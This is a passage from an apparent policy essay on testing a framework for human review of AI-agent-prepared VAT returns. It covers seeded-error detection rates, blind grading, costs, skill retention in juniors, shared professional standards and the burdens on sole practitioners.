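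The main measure of success should be the share of deliberately planted errors that supervisors catch. Suppose they catch 60% without the framework and 75% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the body would need about 150 planted errors with the framework and 150 without it. It would need several times as many after allowing for each supervisor checking many of them. If 24 practices each planted four errors a month, the trial would produce 1,440 in 15 months.

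Real errors are too rare to be the main measure. To detect a fall in serious errors from 2% of submitted returns to 1%, graders would have to check about 4,600 returns. At 45 minutes each, that would take 3,450 hours. The body could instead grade a smaller random sample, which would show whether the seeded errors resembled the real ones.

Someone outside the team should plant errors in the work after the preparer finishes and before the supervisor starts the checklist. Software should block submission until that person has removed them. The errors should include mistakes that juniors have made, mistakes that agents have made, and some that aren't on any list. Planting the same errors at random in the juniors' work and the agent's work would also show whether supervisors trust the agent too much.

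The graders shouldn't know which practice a return came from, whether that practice had started using the framework, or whether a junior or an agent prepared it. They should work out the VAT from the client's records before they see the submitted figure, so that a plausible answer doesn't influence them. Two graders should check some of the same returns to measure how closely they agree.

The test should also compare the reviewed returns with what the agent would have submitted alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. But in the experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. AI agents selected the studies and extracted the results,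 with only small human checks, and the effects varied widely between experiments. Even with these limitations, the findings are a reason for the body not to assume that a reviewer improves every return. If the practices save the agent's drafts, graders can compare them with the final versions without anyone sending an unchecked return to HMRC.

Practices should record the time that supervisors and juniors spend, late returns, and sound returns that supervisors send back. Suppose that each month the framework takes an extra 20 hours, at £60 an hour, and prevents two serious errors. Preventing each error then costs £600. That is well worth spending to avoid the £9,000 claim, but not to avoid an error just over the £100 threshold. The practice might reasonably raise the threshold and spend more time on the riskiest returns.

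Skill loss takes longer to measure, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that their estimates don't show how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. Each practice could randomly assign some juniors to keep preparing returns and others to mostly check the agent's. Every six months, all of them would prepare one return without AI and look for planted errors in another. If the juniors who mostly checked returns fell behind, the practice could have them prepare some themselves, as Bara recommends, and then test whether that helped.

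As with surgical checklists, researchers should also watch some of the checks and report every practice's results. Bara expects that teams under pressure may drop seeded errors and outside audits first. If several practices did so during the trial, that would be a good reason to simplify the framework.

### Common standards and small practices

A common standard would let the body compare practices and stop any practice from undercutting the others by checking less. But a common checklist could lead every practice to miss the same errors, while practices that write their own lists are more likely to discover different ones.

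The tax profession already has a shared code that leaves practices some freedom. ICAS's *Professional bodies publish guidance on using AI for tax work* says that seven UK bodies share a mandatory code, Professional Conduct in Relation to Taxation (PCRT), supported by guidance on particular topics. ICAEW's *Topical guidance covering the application of PCRT to the ethical use* (2026) tells members to review AI output as if a less experienced junior had prepared it. It also advises caution with an updated tool until it has proved at least as good as the old one. A practice still has to decide how many returns to read or how to test the new version.

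The body could standardise the definitions, the way practices measure their hit rates, and the reporting of new kinds of error. Each practice could then choose its own checklist and sample sizes, provided it met the same target for catching seeded errors. The body could also supply the seeded errors from a shared collection. It would need to keep the collection private and refresh it so that staff and AI developers couldn't learn the answers.

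Small practices would need more checking time per return. If one of a sole practitioner's 20 monthly returns is faulty, she has to read 19 of them for a 95% chance of finding it, so sampling saves her almost no time. Testing after an update also takes longer per return, because two hours of testing adds about a minute to each of 100 returns but 12 minutes to each of ten. She has to work unpaid, charge her clients more, or check less and leave them with the risk.

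She also has nobody else to check her work. ICAEW's *Help from HMRC with VAT compliance controls* says that more than one person should be involved in a return, because it needs both preparation and review. Bara's framework allows people working alone to review their own work with a checklist, but they may miss the same mistakes again. If the agent prepares the return and she reviews it, the work gets a second look. ICAEW warns that some tax software can prepare and submit returns with human review as an option, and people with no time to spare will be most tempted to skip it.

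Two small practices could review a sample of each other's returns, with their clients' permission. The professional body could also test common software once after each update and publish the results, paying for this through membership fees that rise with a firm's income. Large firms might object to subsidising small ones, but they would also learn about errors that their own tests had missed. Small practices would still need to check that the software worked with their own clients' records.
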